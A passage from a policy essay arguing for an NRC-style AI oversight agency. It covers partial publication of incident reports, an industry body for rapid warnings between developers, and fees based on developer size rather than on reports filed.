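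An AI agency could publish some parts of a report and withhold others. When an NRC employee objected to a 2024 proposal, the NRC prepared a public version of the objection, a nonpublic one and a third with security-related information. An AI agency could publish which barrier failed, for how long, how the problem was found and what fixed it. It could withhold the technical details of an exploit until the affected companies had patched it, and keep private conversations confidential permanently. A fixed publication date, such as 90 days after the written report, would stop a company from delaying publication indefinitely.

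Developers may need some of the details sooner than the public. The nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which promotes high safety standards among plant operators and cooperates with the NRC under a written agreement. AI companies could use a similar body to warn each other within hours. It should supplement the public agency, because its members would have little reason to publish their own failures.

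### Paying for it

Nuclear companies cover nearly all of the NRC's costs through fees for licenses, inspections and other work, according to PolicyRisk. AI developers could pay for their oversight in the same way. The fee should depend on the company's size or computing power rather than on how many reports it files, since a charge per report would give companies a reason not to report.

The largest costs would probably be inspectors and investigators, and the developers' work of testing barriers and keeping logs. The notices themselves would be cheap. The NRC estimated that dropping six kinds of phone call would have saved the entire US nuclear industry less than $2 million over the life of the rule. An agency that needs to save money should therefore look for other savings before it gives up early notice, and it should be especially careful about cutting inspections and notices at the same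 time.
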